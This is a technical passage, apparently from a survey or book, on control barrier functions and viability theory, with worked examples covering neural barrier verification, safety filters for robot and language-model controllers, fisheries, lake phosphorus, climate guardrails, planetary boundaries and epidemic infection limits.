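An adaptive α mainly addresses slowness. The filter can use a shallow α when conditions are uncertain and a steeper one otherwise. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar also describe a method in which a neural network predicts how long the robot will spend in deadlock and adjusts α to shorten that time. Chen and colleagues' result implies that adjusting α cannot remove an equilibrium from the boundary of a fixed safe set and can only change the robot's path so that it avoids that equilibrium.

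The system stays safe when α changes, as long as α's steepness stays below a fixed limit and an allowed input always exists. Changing α₁ in a high-order barrier needs more care, because α₁ helps define the safe set. For the braking vehicle, a gain of 1.25 allows a speed of 4 m/s at 3.2 metres from the wall, but a gain of 1 requires 4 metres. If the controller lowers the gain to 1 then, the vehicle is outside its new safe set and the invariance proof no longer applies.

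A planner above the filter can deal with traps that no local correction would remove. It uses a map to choose a route and gives the nominal controller intermediate goals along it. To get from (5, 0) past the 4-metre ellipse, one intermediate goal at (2, 3) is enough. Both straight legs are clear, and the route is 7.8 metres long instead of 5. The filter still checks every command, so a bad plan can waste time but cannot cause a collision as long as the barrier is valid. But the guarantee of reaching the goal now depends on the map. If someone parks a cart across the route, the robot can get stuck behind it until the planner finds another way, and in a crowd the planner may not find one.

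## Neural controllers with learned barrier functions

Most of the controllers described above are short formulas or programs that engineers can read. A neural network that steers a robot may contain billions of trained parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them what it will do in a new situation. A barrier function can still keep such a robot safe, but the designer must prove different things depending on whether the network is the controller, contains the filter, or is the barrier function.

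### Networks as controllers

A safety filter with a hand-made barrier works the same way around a neural network as around any other nominal controller. Wabersich and colleagues include learned controllers and human operators among the sources of inputs that a filter can correct. In the tank, the filter limits the inflow to 0.5(10 − x) metres per hour, so dh/dt never drops below −0.5h, whatever the network outputs. The invariance proof uses no other fact about the controller, so the designer doesn't need to analyse the network, however large it is. The guarantee depends on the barrier, the model of the system and the measurements of its state.

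This makes filters useful in *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Early in training, many of its actions are close to random, and a filter lets it explore without entering forbidden states. But the learning algorithm has to account for the filter's corrections. If the controller requests 3 metres per hour and the filter lets in 1, the reward reflects an inflow of 1. A controller can also come to depend on the filter. One that always requests the maximum inflow may do well in training but will flood the tank without the filter.

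A filter added after training can reduce performance, because the network never learned how the filter would change its outputs. BarrierNet, which Wei Xiao, Daniela Rus and colleagues published in 2023, makes the filter part of the network. Its last layer solves the quadratic program, and earlier layers supply the requested input and the gains in the barrier condition. Training adjusts the earlier layers using the derivative of the program's solution.

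For the vehicle approaching a wall, the condition was u ≥ −2av − a²p. At 4 metres and a closing speed of 3 m/s, a gain of 1 requires braking at 2 m/s². If the earlier layers output less than this, the last layer outputs exactly 2 m/s², and small changes in the earlier layers' output have no effect. But raising the gain slightly lowers the required braking, so training will raise the gain if human drivers in the training data braked less at that point.

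The guarantee comes from the constraint, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the training data. But it requires gains that the brakes can support, and a gain that varies during the drive still changes the safe set. *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2026) describes how to learn parameters that keep the quadratic program solvable.

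### Training a neural barrier

When the network is the barrier function h, the safety proof depends on the network, because the filter uses the value and gradient of h at every state. Designers accept this dependence because a barrier is often too hard to write by hand. Sum-of-squares programming generally needs polynomial dynamics, whereas a network can represent complicated safe sets for almost any dynamics. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) describe the usual training method as minimising a differentiable version of the CBF conditions.

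To write such a loss, let

B(x) = max over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)).

The CBF condition is B(x) ≥ 0. With a small positive margin ε, a typical loss is the sum of three averages:

- max(0, ε − h(x)) over sampled states labelled safe;
- max(0, ε + h(x)) over sampled forbidden states;
- max(0, ε − B(x)) over sampled states where h(x) ≥ 0.

Each term is zero when its condition holds with margin ε and grows with the size of the violation. Without the term for safe states, the network could satisfy the other two conditions by outputting −1 everywhere, which would leave its safe set empty.

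A state can satisfy the constraint and still lie outside the viability kernel, as when the vehicle is 1.4 metres from the wall and moving at 4 m/s. If the designer labels such a state safe, no valid barrier can bring the loss to zero. Expert demonstrations can provide better labels, an approach that *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) traces to Robey and colleagues.

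### A barrier that fails between samples

A network can bring this loss to zero and still be wrong. Take the earlier system dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, where x must not exceed 2. Above x = 1, even the strongest input leaves x rising. Suppose the samples are 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 3, with 0 and 0.5 labelled safe and 2.5 and 3 forbidden. With α(h) = h and ε = 0.25, suppose training produces

h(x) = 1.25 − x.

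The best input gives dh/dt = 1 − x, so B(x) = 2.25 − 2x. At the samples 0, 0.5 and 1, where h is positive, B is 2.25, 1.25 and 0.25. At the labelled samples, h also has the right sign with enough margin, so the loss is zero.

But B is negative between 1.125 and 1.25, where there is no sample. A system that starts at 1.2 is in the claimed safe set, yet it passes 2 after 1.6 seconds even under the strongest input. The filter doesn't keep the system out of this interval. If the nominal controller always requests u = 1, a filtered system that starts at 0 rises to 1.125, where even the strongest input can no longer satisfy the barrier condition, and continues into the forbidden region.

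A few more samples would reveal the problem in one dimension, but the gaps are much harder to find with more state variables. If a violation covers one-twentieth of the range of each of six variables, a million random samples will miss it about 98% of the time. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also warn that random sampling is not enough when the condition must hold over a whole region.

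### Checking every state

A verifier checks whole regions instead of points. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into boxes.
2. On each box, compute bounds on h and B that hold for every state in it.
3. Accept the box if h is negative throughout, or if it contains no forbidden state and B is zero or positive throughout.
4. If the bounds are inconclusive, look for a state that breaks a condition. If there is none, split the box and repeat.
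5. If a violation turns up, add that state to the training data, retrain the network and start again.

In the example, the boxes are intervals. Repeatedly halving the interval from 0 to 3 isolates the interval from 1.125 to about 1.22, where h is positive and B is negative everywhere except at the left end. Any point inside is therefore a counterexample. Suppose retraining with the extra sample x = 1.2 gives h(x) = 0.9 − x, for which B(x) = 1.9 − 2x. Four splits are now enough to prove the barrier valid, since B is at least 0.025 everywhere up to 0.9375 and h is negative above that. The new barrier excludes the states between 0.9 and 1, even though the system could also have stayed safe from those states.

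For a real network, the difficult step is computing the bounds. *Linear bound propagation* bounds each nonlinear function in the network with two straight lines, one above it and one below. For example, a *ReLU* neuron outputs max(0, z), so if z lies between −1 and 1, the output is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The verifier combines these bounds layer by layer to get two linear functions of the state, one that is never above h on the box and one that is never below it. A linear function reaches its extreme values on a box at the corners, so they are easy to compute. Splitting the box helps because the lines fit better on smaller boxes. For this neuron, the largest gap between the two lines is 1 when z ranges from −1 to 1, but only 0.1 when z ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

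B also contains the gradient of h, which is a product of the slopes of all the layers, multiplied in turn by the dynamics. The verifier therefore has to bound products of uncertain quantities. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) ≥ 0, and so

ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀,

which is again linear in a and b. The maximum over u is simpler. Because dh/dt is linear in u, the best input is at a corner of the allowed set, and Li and colleagues check only those corners.

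Designers can also use the bounds during training, which is called *certified training*. The loss then penalizes the worst value that the verifier cannot rule out on each box, instead of the value at a sample. Li and colleagues report that, for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, a model from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### From a trained barrier to a verified one

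Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024) applied this process to several simulated vehicles in *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation*. One was a Dubins car, the standard model of a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Its state is its position and heading. Because it cannot brake, it has to start turning early to avoid an obstacle, so how close it can safely get depends on its heading.

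The barrier was a trained ReLU network. Each state variable's range was divided into 20 parts, which split the state space into boxes, and every box that the boundary h = 0 passes through was checked. Some networks were also trained with *adversarial training*, which looks for the states where the barrier condition fails worst and trains on those. The table gives the percentage of boundary boxes verified with α(h) = 0.5h and a limited number of splits. The earlier method bounds the gradient and the dynamics separately, so it does not account for how they vary together.

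| System | State variables | Earlier method | Hu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | 3 | 49% | 73% | 73% |
| Point robot | 4 | 36% | 40% | 40% |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 32% | 38% | 40% |

An unverified box may still be safe, because the bounds may be too loose to prove it. But a barrier with 73% of its boundary verified has no invariance guarantee, since the car could leave the safe set through the other 27%. The boxes directly in front of the Dubins car were the hardest to verify.

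Hu and colleagues then removed the limit on splitting and used α(h) = 0.1h. For the Dubins car, the verifier proved the condition on every boundary box, in seconds for the smallest network and minutes for the largest. The paper does not report full verification for the point robot or the quadrotor. These are harder partly because they have more boxes. Dividing each variable into 20 parts gives 8,000 boxes for three variables and 64 million for six, although the boundary crosses only some of them.

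Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, found a gap in this proof. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so its boundary has corners where the gradient doesn't exist. Hu and colleagues assign a gradient at these corners, which Ren and colleagues argue is not rigorous for proving invariance. Their method finds every flat piece that the boundary crosses and checks that the motion does not point out of the set on any of them, including at the edges. They prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient, so a violation shows that the set is not invariant.

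They applied the method to 24 trained networks for systems without a control input. It proved 17 valid and 7 invalid, so a trained barrier can easily be invalid. The method is slow for larger problems. The longest run, for a system with six state variables and a network of only 24 neurons, took more than eight hours, assuming the reported time of about 31,000 is in seconds.

### Faster verifiers

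Vertovec and colleagues avoid the problem of corners by using smooth networks. They also divide the space into triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, which they found more effective than boxes. They verified the whole state space of six benchmark systems on an ordinary desktop computer. Five took between 2 seconds and 2.5 minutes each, while the sixth took 36 minutes and required more than three million regions.

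They compared the new method with dReal, a solver that works with the exact nonlinear formulas. On the two easiest benchmarks, dReal took 11 and 30 minutes, while the new method took 2 and 6 seconds. dReal ran out of time on the next two, one of which used a network with three hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons.

In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tightened the gradient bounds further by using the exact shapes of the smooth functions in the network. Their method raised verification success to as much as 100% in tests on a pendulum, a Dubins car and a planar quadrotor. Verifiers have advanced quickly, but these test systems are small. A planar quadrotor has only six state variables, while a robot arm with seven joints has fourteen. The proofs also cover only the model given to the verifier,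 so if the real quadrotor responds late, as the truck did, the designer still needs a robust margin.

### Statistical guarantees

When a full proof would take too long, designers can estimate how often a barrier is wrong. *Conformal prediction* uses errors on held-out examples to bound the error on a new one. Suppose a network estimates the safety margin of each state, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes. The designer draws 999 new random states, calculates their true margins and records how much the network overestimates each one. Let δ be the tenth-largest overestimate. For another state from the same distribution, the chance of an overestimate larger than δ is at most 1%. Subtracting δ from the network's output everywhere gives a smaller, more reliable safe set.

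*Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies this kind of correction to a learned reachability solution. With V for the true margin and V_θ for the learned one, the guarantee is

P(V(x) ≤ 0 | V_θ(x) > δ) < ε.

Here ε is the accepted probability of error. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses a related method for barriers learned from expert demonstrations.

These methods are practical for systems too large for a verifier, but the probability applies to a state drawn at random, and the states a controller reaches aren't random. In the one-dimensional example, the controller that always requests u = 1 would drive the filtered system into the interval where B is negative on every run, even if that interval were a thousand times narrower. The guarantee also holds only while new states come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, so a robot that moves to a different building may need a new calibration.

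*Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) draws random boxes, tries to verify each one and calculates a lower bound on the share of all such boxes that would pass. If 1,000 out of 1,000 boxes passed, for example, the designer could be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of all such boxes would. This gives a proof for each verified box and a statistical claim about the rest. For the quadrotor, the checks cover only individual points.

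The paper also compares a learned barrier with a hand-designed high-order CBF on a planar aircraft and a quadrotor. Both vehicles must tilt before they can accelerate sideways, so the distance to an obstacle is a poor guide to safety. In tests that started at high speed, the learned barrier classed 118 starts as safe (70 for the aircraft and 48 for the quadrotor), and none of them ended in a collision. If the starts were independent, this result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 2.5%.

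The results were mixed for the other starts. The aircraft could have avoided a collision by braking in 148 of its fast starts. It collided in 11 of these with the learned barrier and in 2 with the hand-designed barrier at a high gain. The learned barrier had not classed any of those 11 starts as safe. The quadrotor also had fewer collisions overall with the hand-designed barrier (133 to 164) than with the learned one (182 or 183). However, the hand-designed barrier let vehicles that started from rest hit obstacles on maps not used in training. In the same test, the aircraft with the learned barrier entered the safety margin around obstacles in four runs but never hit one.

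### Robots controlled by vision-language-action models

A *vision-language-action model* is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. It is far too large for the verifiers above, so researchers put a filter around it. *VLSA* (2025) proposes a safety layer that can be added to existing models, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several parts of a robot arm and moving hazards.

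*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes KNOWS, a filter that needs no extra training. It uses the model's *attention heads*, the parts of the network that determine which areas of an image influence the output, to identify the object the robot is reaching for. It treats other objects as obstacles and tracks their positions. A CBF quadratic program then uses the latest positions to correct every movement command.

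KNOWS reduced collision rates by up to 43% on SafeLIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks with added safety tests. That reduction is relative to earlier methods, not to an unfiltered robot. A robot in deadlock also avoids collisions, so collision rates need to be read alongside task success.

The filter's safety proof assumes that the state it receives is correct. Wabersich and colleagues assume direct measurements, but a robot with a camera has to infer where objects are. Suppose a filter limits a gripper's velocity as it approaches a glass, and the tracker places the glass 3 centimetres too far away. The filter will let the gripper move until the estimated distance is zero, but the gripper will hit the glass when the estimate is still 3 centimetres. A 3-centimetre margin prevents this if the error is never larger. No margin helps if the tracker fails to detect the glass, because the filter's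 quadratic program then has no constraint for it.

KNOWS also relies on the controller's attention heads to tell targets from obstacles, whereas a hand-made filter normally works without any analysis of the controller. If the heads mark the glass as the target, the filter will let the gripper touch it. The proof therefore covers only objects that the tracker detects, that the filter treats as obstacles and whose estimated positions are accurate enough. The barrier theorem cannot establish these conditions, but tests can measure how often they hold in a particular setting.

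Language models can also work at a higher level, choosing goals and leaving the movements to a conventional controller. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, recommend this arrangement, with a fast, certified controller keeping the system stable between the language model's slower decisions. They treat a slow answer as a delay, a failed request as a lost message and a false answer as a disturbance whose size is bounded with some probability. If the certified controller tolerates disturbances, the whole system should stay within limits that depend on the size of the language model's errors. Du and Chan present this as a design template rather than a theorem, and call the lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem.

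Safety depends on what the language model is allowed to change. If it gives a vehicle a goal on the far side of a wall, the filter still stops the vehicle before the wall. But in Du and Chan's framework, the model may also set the constraints. If it moves the wall 10 metres back in the filter's map, the filter will enforce the wrong limit and let the vehicle crash.

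## Lakes, fisheries and the climate: staying within ecological limits

Ecologists and economists use viability kernels for systems that they understand less well than a truck and can steer only slowly. Jean-Pierre Aubin and his collaborators developed viability theory for such problems. It finds all the policies that respect the constraints and leaves the choice among them open, whereas optimisation looks for the one policy that scores highest on some measure.

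### A fishery with a minimum catch

Suppose a fish stock B, in thousands of tonnes, can grow to at most 100, and a fleet catches C a year:

dB/dt = 0.4B(1 − B/100) − C.

The fishers need a catch of at least 7.5 a year to stay in business, and the stock must stay above 10.

Natural growth equals 7.5 at stocks of 25 and 75. It is higher between them and lower outside them, so a stock below 25 shrinks even at the minimum catch. The viability kernel is therefore B ≥ 25. Stocks between 10 and 25 meet both requirements today, but will eventually fall below 10 under any permitted catch. At the minimum catch, a stock of 20 falls to 10 in less than five years, and a stock of 24 takes about twelve.

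In the terms used for vehicles, B − 10 is only a candidate barrier. At a stock of 10, natural growth is 3.6, so the fleet would have to catch less than it needs. The function B − 25 is a valid barrier for stocks up to 100. With α(h) = 0.5h it requires

C ≤ 0.4B(1 − B/100) + 0.5(B − 25).

At a stock of 25 this leaves one permitted catch, 7.5. At 30, the regulator can choose anything from 7.5 to 10.9.

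The stock grows fastest at B = 50, by 10 a year. If the fishers need to catch more than that each year, the kernel is empty, but the failure can take decades to appear. With a required catch of 10.5, a stock that starts at 100 takes about 59 years to fall to 10. Decades of good catches are therefore weak evidence that a catch level is sustainable.

### Fleets that change slowly

The example assumes that the catch can change at once. Béné, Doyen and Gabay (2000), in *A viability analysis for a bio-economic model*, which a journal published in 2001, drop this assumption. Their state has two parts, the stock x and the fishing effort e, which is roughly the number of active boats:

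dx/dt = rx(1 − x/l) − qex, de/dt = u.

Here r is the growth rate, l is the largest possible stock, and q measures how easily boats catch fish. The regulator chooses u, the rate at which the fleet grows or shrinks, within fixed limits. The main constraint is that the fishery must never lose money:

pqex − ce − F ≥ 0,

where p is the price of fish, c the cost per unit of effort and F the fixed costs.

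They find that the kernel is empty if r is below 4pq²Fl/(pql − c)². If c is zero, the kernel is non-empty only if the largest sustainable catch, rl/4, earns enough to cover the fixed costs. The limit of 10 in the first example is also rl/4, calculated as 0.4 × 100/4.

If r is high enough and the fleet can never become too large, every state that meets the constraints is in the kernel, so the fishery needs no regulation. If the fleet can grow larger, part of the kernel's edge is a curve where the fleet has to start shrinking as fast as possible. Beyond the curve, the fishery will eventually lose money whatever the regulator does, even if it is profitable today.

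Suppose the fleet in the first example catches 12 a year and can reduce this by at most 1 each year. Because the catch can only fall slowly, the stock has to be at least about 33, not 25. A stock of 30 would fall below 25 after a year and a half, when the catch would still be about 10.5.

Béné and colleagues contrast this approach with the usual economic one, which maximises total profit over time and gives less weight to future profits. The most profitable plan may involve closing the fishery for a while, even though the fishers still have fixed costs to pay. It may even involve fishing the stock to extinction, if fish multiply more slowly than money invested elsewhere. The plan also depends on how heavily the economist discounts the future, which Béné and colleagues call a rather arbitrary choice.

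For states outside the kernel, the *time of crisis* is the shortest total time for which the fishery must run at a loss. Some crises are reversible. In the first example, closing the fishery would bring a stock of 20 back to 25 in about nine months, if the fishers could survive without income. Others never end, because the fleet is too large to shrink before the stock collapses.

### A lake with a tipping point

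Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, uses the same theory for a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from fertiliser and manure washes into the lake and makes it murky. Once there is enough phosphorus in the water, the sediment releases more, which can keep the lake murky after the farms cut back. With Martin's parameter values, the phosphorus P in the water follows

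dP/dt = L − bP + P⁸/(1 + P⁸),

where L is the yearly input from farms, b is the rate at which the lake loses phosphorus, and the last term is the release from the sediment.

In Martin's main calculations, the lake counts as clear while P is at most 0.5. Farms need an L of at least 0.1 to be profitable, and regulation caps it at 1. Because farmers need time to change their methods, L can change by at most 0.1 a year, so going from the highest input to the lowest takes at least nine years. The state is therefore the pair (L, P), and the kernel again has an edge where farmers must start cutting L at the maximum rate.

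Whether the lake can recover from a mistake depends on b. In the equation, a lake with b = 0.8 jumps to a high phosphorus level if the input stays above about 0.51, and clears again only if the input falls below about 0.14. The farms can operate with an input of 0.1, so this lake can recover. With b = 0.4, the lake jumps at an input of about 0.23, and even cutting the input to zero would not reverse it.

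Martin uses this model to define resilience, a word ecologists often use loosely. Resilience is 1 divided by the lowest possible cost of restoring the desired property within a set time after the worst shock considered, such as a flood that washes phosphorus into the lake. The cost might be the number of years the lake spends murky. Resilience is infinite if the shock leaves the system in the kernel and zero if recovery is impossible.

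In a lake with b = 0.8, an input of 0.2 and P = 0.25, a shock that raises P by at most 0.25 leaves the water clear, so the lake's resilience to such shocks is infinite. A shock of 0.5 makes the lake murky for about 0.8 years even if farms cut their input as fast as they can, which gives a resilience of about 1.2. If b is 0.4 and the input is already at its minimum, any shock that raises P above about 0.87 makes the lake permanently murky, and the resilience is zero.

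These numbers also depend on what counts as a cost. In a second version, Martin lets farms run at a loss for a time and adds those losses to the cost. The lowest-cost policy is then to cut the input below 0.1 so that the lake recovers faster, then raise it again. How deep the cut should be depends on the weight given to clear water relative to farm income, which the mathematics does not determine.

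Martin considers a single shock followed by undisturbed recovery, and says this is rare in real ecosystems. In 2013, Charles Rougé, Jean-Denis Mathias and Guillaume Deffuant extended the definition to lakes with continual random disturbances. They replaced the cost with the highest achievable probability of returning, within a given time, to states where the lake is likely to stay clear.

### Certain, random and worst-case kernels

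Kernels have two common definitions under uncertainty. A *worst-case* kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the constraints satisfied under every disturbance within stated bounds. A *stochastic* kernel contains the states from which some policy keeps the constraints satisfied for T years with probability at least β.

A stochastic kernel usually needs a finite time horizon T. Suppose a disease that kills 95% of the fish has a 1% chance of striking each year. An outbreak would reduce any stock of up to 100 to 5 or less. The chance of avoiding the disease is 90.4% over ten years and 81.8% over twenty, and it approaches zero as the period grows. The table compares the kernels for the fishery with a minimum catch of 7.5.

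| Assumption about the fish | Requirement | Stocks in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Growth coefficient is exactly 0.4 | Limits hold forever | 25 or more |
| Coefficient varies between 0.32 and 0.48 | Limits hold forever in the worst case | 37.5 or more |
| Coefficient varies between 0.28 and 0.52 | Limits hold forever in the worst case | None |
| 0.4, with a 1% yearly chance of disease | 90% chance of lasting 10 years | 23.4 or more |
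| 0.4, with a 1% yearly chance of disease | 90% chance of lasting 20 years | None |

The fourth kernel is larger than the first, even though the fish also face disease, because it includes stocks that last slightly longer than ten years but will fail even without the disease. A stochastic kernel with a short horizon can therefore hide the slow failures that viability analysis is meant to reveal. The worst-case kernel avoids this problem, but it may be empty, in which case it gives a regulator no guidance.

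Random variation matters a great deal in real fisheries because the number of young fish changes from year to year. Martinet and colleagues model this variation for the Bay of Biscay, where trawlers that catch Nephrops, a small lobster, also catch young hake by accident. Their constraints are both biological and economic.

### When the parameters are wrong

Suppose a regulator believes that the growth coefficient is 0.4, but it is actually 0.32. The true kernel starts at 37.5, so a stock of 30 looks safe but will fall to 10 in about ten years at the minimum catch. An error of 20% raises the lower edge of the kernel by half, and an error of more than 25% leaves no safe stock.

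The regulator could notice the error in time only if a survey detected a difference of less than 2 in a stock of 30, even though nobody can count the fish directly. At that stock, the model predicts a rise of 0.9 over the next year, while the true stock falls at a rate of 0.8 a year.

Mistakes about the lake can be worse. With an input of 0.3, a lake with b = 0.8 settles at a safe phosphorus level of about 0.38. If b is really 0.4, the same input eventually pushes the level above 3, and no later cut in the input will bring it back down. Martin warns that the parameters are very hard to estimate and suggests giving each one a range instead of a single value, which leads to a worst-case kernel. The model also leaves out phosphorus stored in the sediment and soil, which changes slowly but matters over long periods. A later study, *Lake eutrophication*, adds phosphorus in the sediment as a third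 state variable and allows for uncertainty in some parameters.

### From climate limits to emissions

In a statement for the first UN climate conference, the German government's scientific advisers on global change worked backwards from a limit on climate change (WBGU, 1995). They first estimated how much climate change people and ecosystems could bear, which defined a "tolerance window" for the future climate. They then used simplified models of the climate and the carbon cycle to find the set of emission paths that would keep the climate within that window.

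This became the *tolerable windows approach*. Petschel-Held, Schellnhuber and colleagues set out its theory in *The Tolerable Windows Approach*, where they call the limits guardrails. Some guardrails come from physics, such as the point at which an ocean current would stop, and others are value judgements about how much harm is acceptable. The calculation treats both kinds the same way, but better science can settle only the physical ones.

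Zickfeld and Bruckner, in *Reducing the Risk of Abrupt Climate Change*, calculate emission corridors for preserving the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries warm water north. They allow for uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much extra fresh water reaches the North Atlantic. A corridor shows the highest and lowest emissions possible in each year on any acceptable path. A path along its upper edge can still fail to preserve the circulation, because high emissions in one decade require lower ones later. The corridor doesn't show this dependence, just as a minimum fish stock of 25 doesn't account for the size of the fleet.

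The results can depend heavily on the climate model. Ferenc Toth and colleagues calculated that emission cuts had to begin by 2015 to keep the loss of potential crop yields in South Asia below 10%. The UN climate science panel describes this calculation in its fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007) and cautions that the date depends on one climate model's regional projections and on the accuracy of the crop damage models.

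### What management can keep or reach

A viability kernel includes both states from which a system stays safe by itself and states from which it stays safe only while somebody keeps correcting it. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) separates the two by comparing what happens by default with what management could achieve. It names the resulting regions after places a boat might drift or row to, and the table describes five of them.

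| Region | What can happen there |
|---|---|
| Shelter | The system stays within its limits without management |
| Glade | Management can bring the system to a shelter without breaking the limits |
| Lake | Management can keep the system within its limits, but can reach a shelter only by breaking them for a while |
| Backwater | Management can keep the system within its limits, but can never reach a shelter |
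| Trench | Management can never bring the system back within its limits |

The first four regions together make up the viability kernel, apart from technical details about its edge. In the fishery, suppose an unregulated fleet would catch 9 a year and a regulator can cut this to 7.5. Stocks above about 34 are then a shelter, and stocks between 25 and 34 are a glade, where regulation is necessary but can eventually end.

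In a "lake", managers must choose between breaking the limits for a time and depending on management forever. Heitzig and colleagues suggest that a rapid move to carbon-free energy could pose this dilemma if it temporarily made poorer countries worse off. They also discuss cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which could keep temperatures within limits. But if a war or technical failure stopped it, the climate would warm very quickly. Cutting emissions could instead lead to a state that needs no such intervention.

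They worked out most of their examples by hand, using models with two variables. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms*, redefine the regions so that a standard viability algorithm can find them. They demonstrate it on a model with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge about renewable energy. The constraints are a maximum for carbon and a minimum for output. Three variables are far too few to describe the Earth, but the algorithm works on a grid, so the computation grows rapidly as variables are added, as it does in reachability analysis for vehicles.

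### Planetary boundaries

The best-known list of global limits is the *planetary boundaries* framework, which Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed in 2009. It sets limits for nine processes that help keep the Earth in the relatively stable condition of the Holocene, the last 11,700 years. The region within all nine limits is the "safe operating space".

Researchers disagree about what kind of region the boundaries enclose. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) describes it as a basin of attraction, a region from which the Earth would settle back into Holocene-like conditions. A basin of attraction is forward invariant. Heitzig and colleagues instead describe the boundaries as simple thresholds that take little account of how the whole system changes over time. They propose using these thresholds as the starting constraints, from which researchers would compute the shelters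 and the other regions.

The second description is more accurate. Even if the nine limits lie inside a basin of attraction, the Earth could start within all of them, cross several and return later. Heitzig and colleagues show this with a simple model of the carbon cycle that has limits on carbon in the air, on land and in the sea. From some states that meet all three limits, the model crosses the climate limit and then the limit for life on land before it returns. This shows that separate thresholds need not form an invariant set, but it is not a forecast, because they chose the parameters fairly arbitrarily. In a real kernel, the safe level of one quantity usually depends on the others.

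The Earth is already outside the list of limits. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), human activity has pushed seven of the nine processes past their boundaries:

- climate change
- loss of biosphere integrity
- land-system change
- freshwater change
- disrupted flows of nitrogen and phosphorus
- novel entities, such as synthetic chemicals and plastics
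- ocean acidification, which crossed its boundary in 2025

Seven of the nine planetary boundaries have been crossed, and climate, biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities are in the high-risk zone, according to Sangomla's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (2026). We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that all seven are at their worst recorded levels. The other two, the ozone layer and particles in the air, have improved over the past decade.

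An invariance proof does not cover a system that starts outside the set, so the practical problem is whether and how fast the Earth can return. In viability theory, the states from which some policy can reach a chosen target form the target's *capture basin*. Mathias, Anderies and Janssen, in *On our rapidly shrinking capacity to comply with the planetary boundaries*, study paths to such targets for carbon dioxide. In their 2017 model, staying below 550 parts per million in 2100 requires cutting emissions by at least 33% by 2055, or 46% if action is delayed. Returning to 350 parts per million by 2100 requires both carbon neutrality and technology that removes carbon from the air before 2060.

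These figures depend on how much carbon forests, soils and oceans keep absorbing. The 2026 health check examines whether current models overestimate the resilience of the land's carbon sink. If they do, the true set of acceptable emission paths is smaller than the computed one.

### Effects on actual decisions

Such limits have influenced policy, but mostly as targets. The 1995 German window allowed at most 2 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels, and the European Union's environment ministers adopted the same limit in 1996. The ministers also had a new report from the UN's climate panel, so it is hard to say how much the German analysis contributed. Switzerland included planetary boundaries in its sustainable development strategy for 2016 to 2019, and researchers regularly compare the country's environmental footprint with them, according to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity,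 Climate and Water* (2024).

The computed kernels didn't determine what the government was allowed to do in either case, and neither Béné and colleagues nor Martin reports that a regulator used the results to set a catch limit or a fertiliser rule. Martin suggests that applying the computed policies to real ecosystems might help them recover, and that comparing the model's trajectories with historical data would be one way to test the model.

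## Epidemics and inflation: limits in systems whose members react

People change their behavior in response to current rules and the rules they expect next year. A controller for an epidemic or an economy can therefore change the dynamics for which its designer proved it safe. Fish, by contrast, do not breed faster or slower because a regulator has announced a new catch limit.

### A limit on infections

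The *SIR model* divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Let S and I be the susceptible and infected shares, γ the rate at which infected people recover, and β the contact rate, which measures how fast they infect others. Then

dS/dt = −βSI, dI/dt = βSI − γI.

A government can push β below its unrestricted value β₀ by closing schools or asking people to stay at home. To keep infections at or below I_max, take h = I_max − I. Its time derivative is γI − βSI, so with α(h) equal to a constant α times h, the barrier condition becomes

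βSI ≤ γI + α(I_max − I).

New infections may exceed recoveries by at most α times the remaining margin. At the limit, the margin is zero and the condition reduces to βS ≤ γ. If infections last ten days on average (γ = 0.1 per day) and 90% of people are susceptible, β may be at most 0.111. The table gives the highest permitted β for a limit of 1%. If β₀ is 0.3, any higher value in the table means that no restrictions are needed.

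| Infected share | Highest β with α = 0.1 | Highest β with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.444 | 0.144 |
| 0.5% | 0.222 | 0.122 |
| 1% | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 2% | 0.056 | 0.106 |

This h is a valid barrier if the government can reduce β as far as it likes. If the strictest order that people will obey leaves β at 0.15, infections still grow by 3.5% a day when they reach the limit, so h is only a candidate barrier.

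The limit also prevents only part of the harm. With infections held at 1%, the susceptible share falls by 0.1 percentage points a day. Restrictions can end when it reaches γ/β₀, or one third, which takes about 19 months. During that time 57% of the population catches the disease, though never enough people at once to exceed hospital capacity.

### The COVID-19 studies

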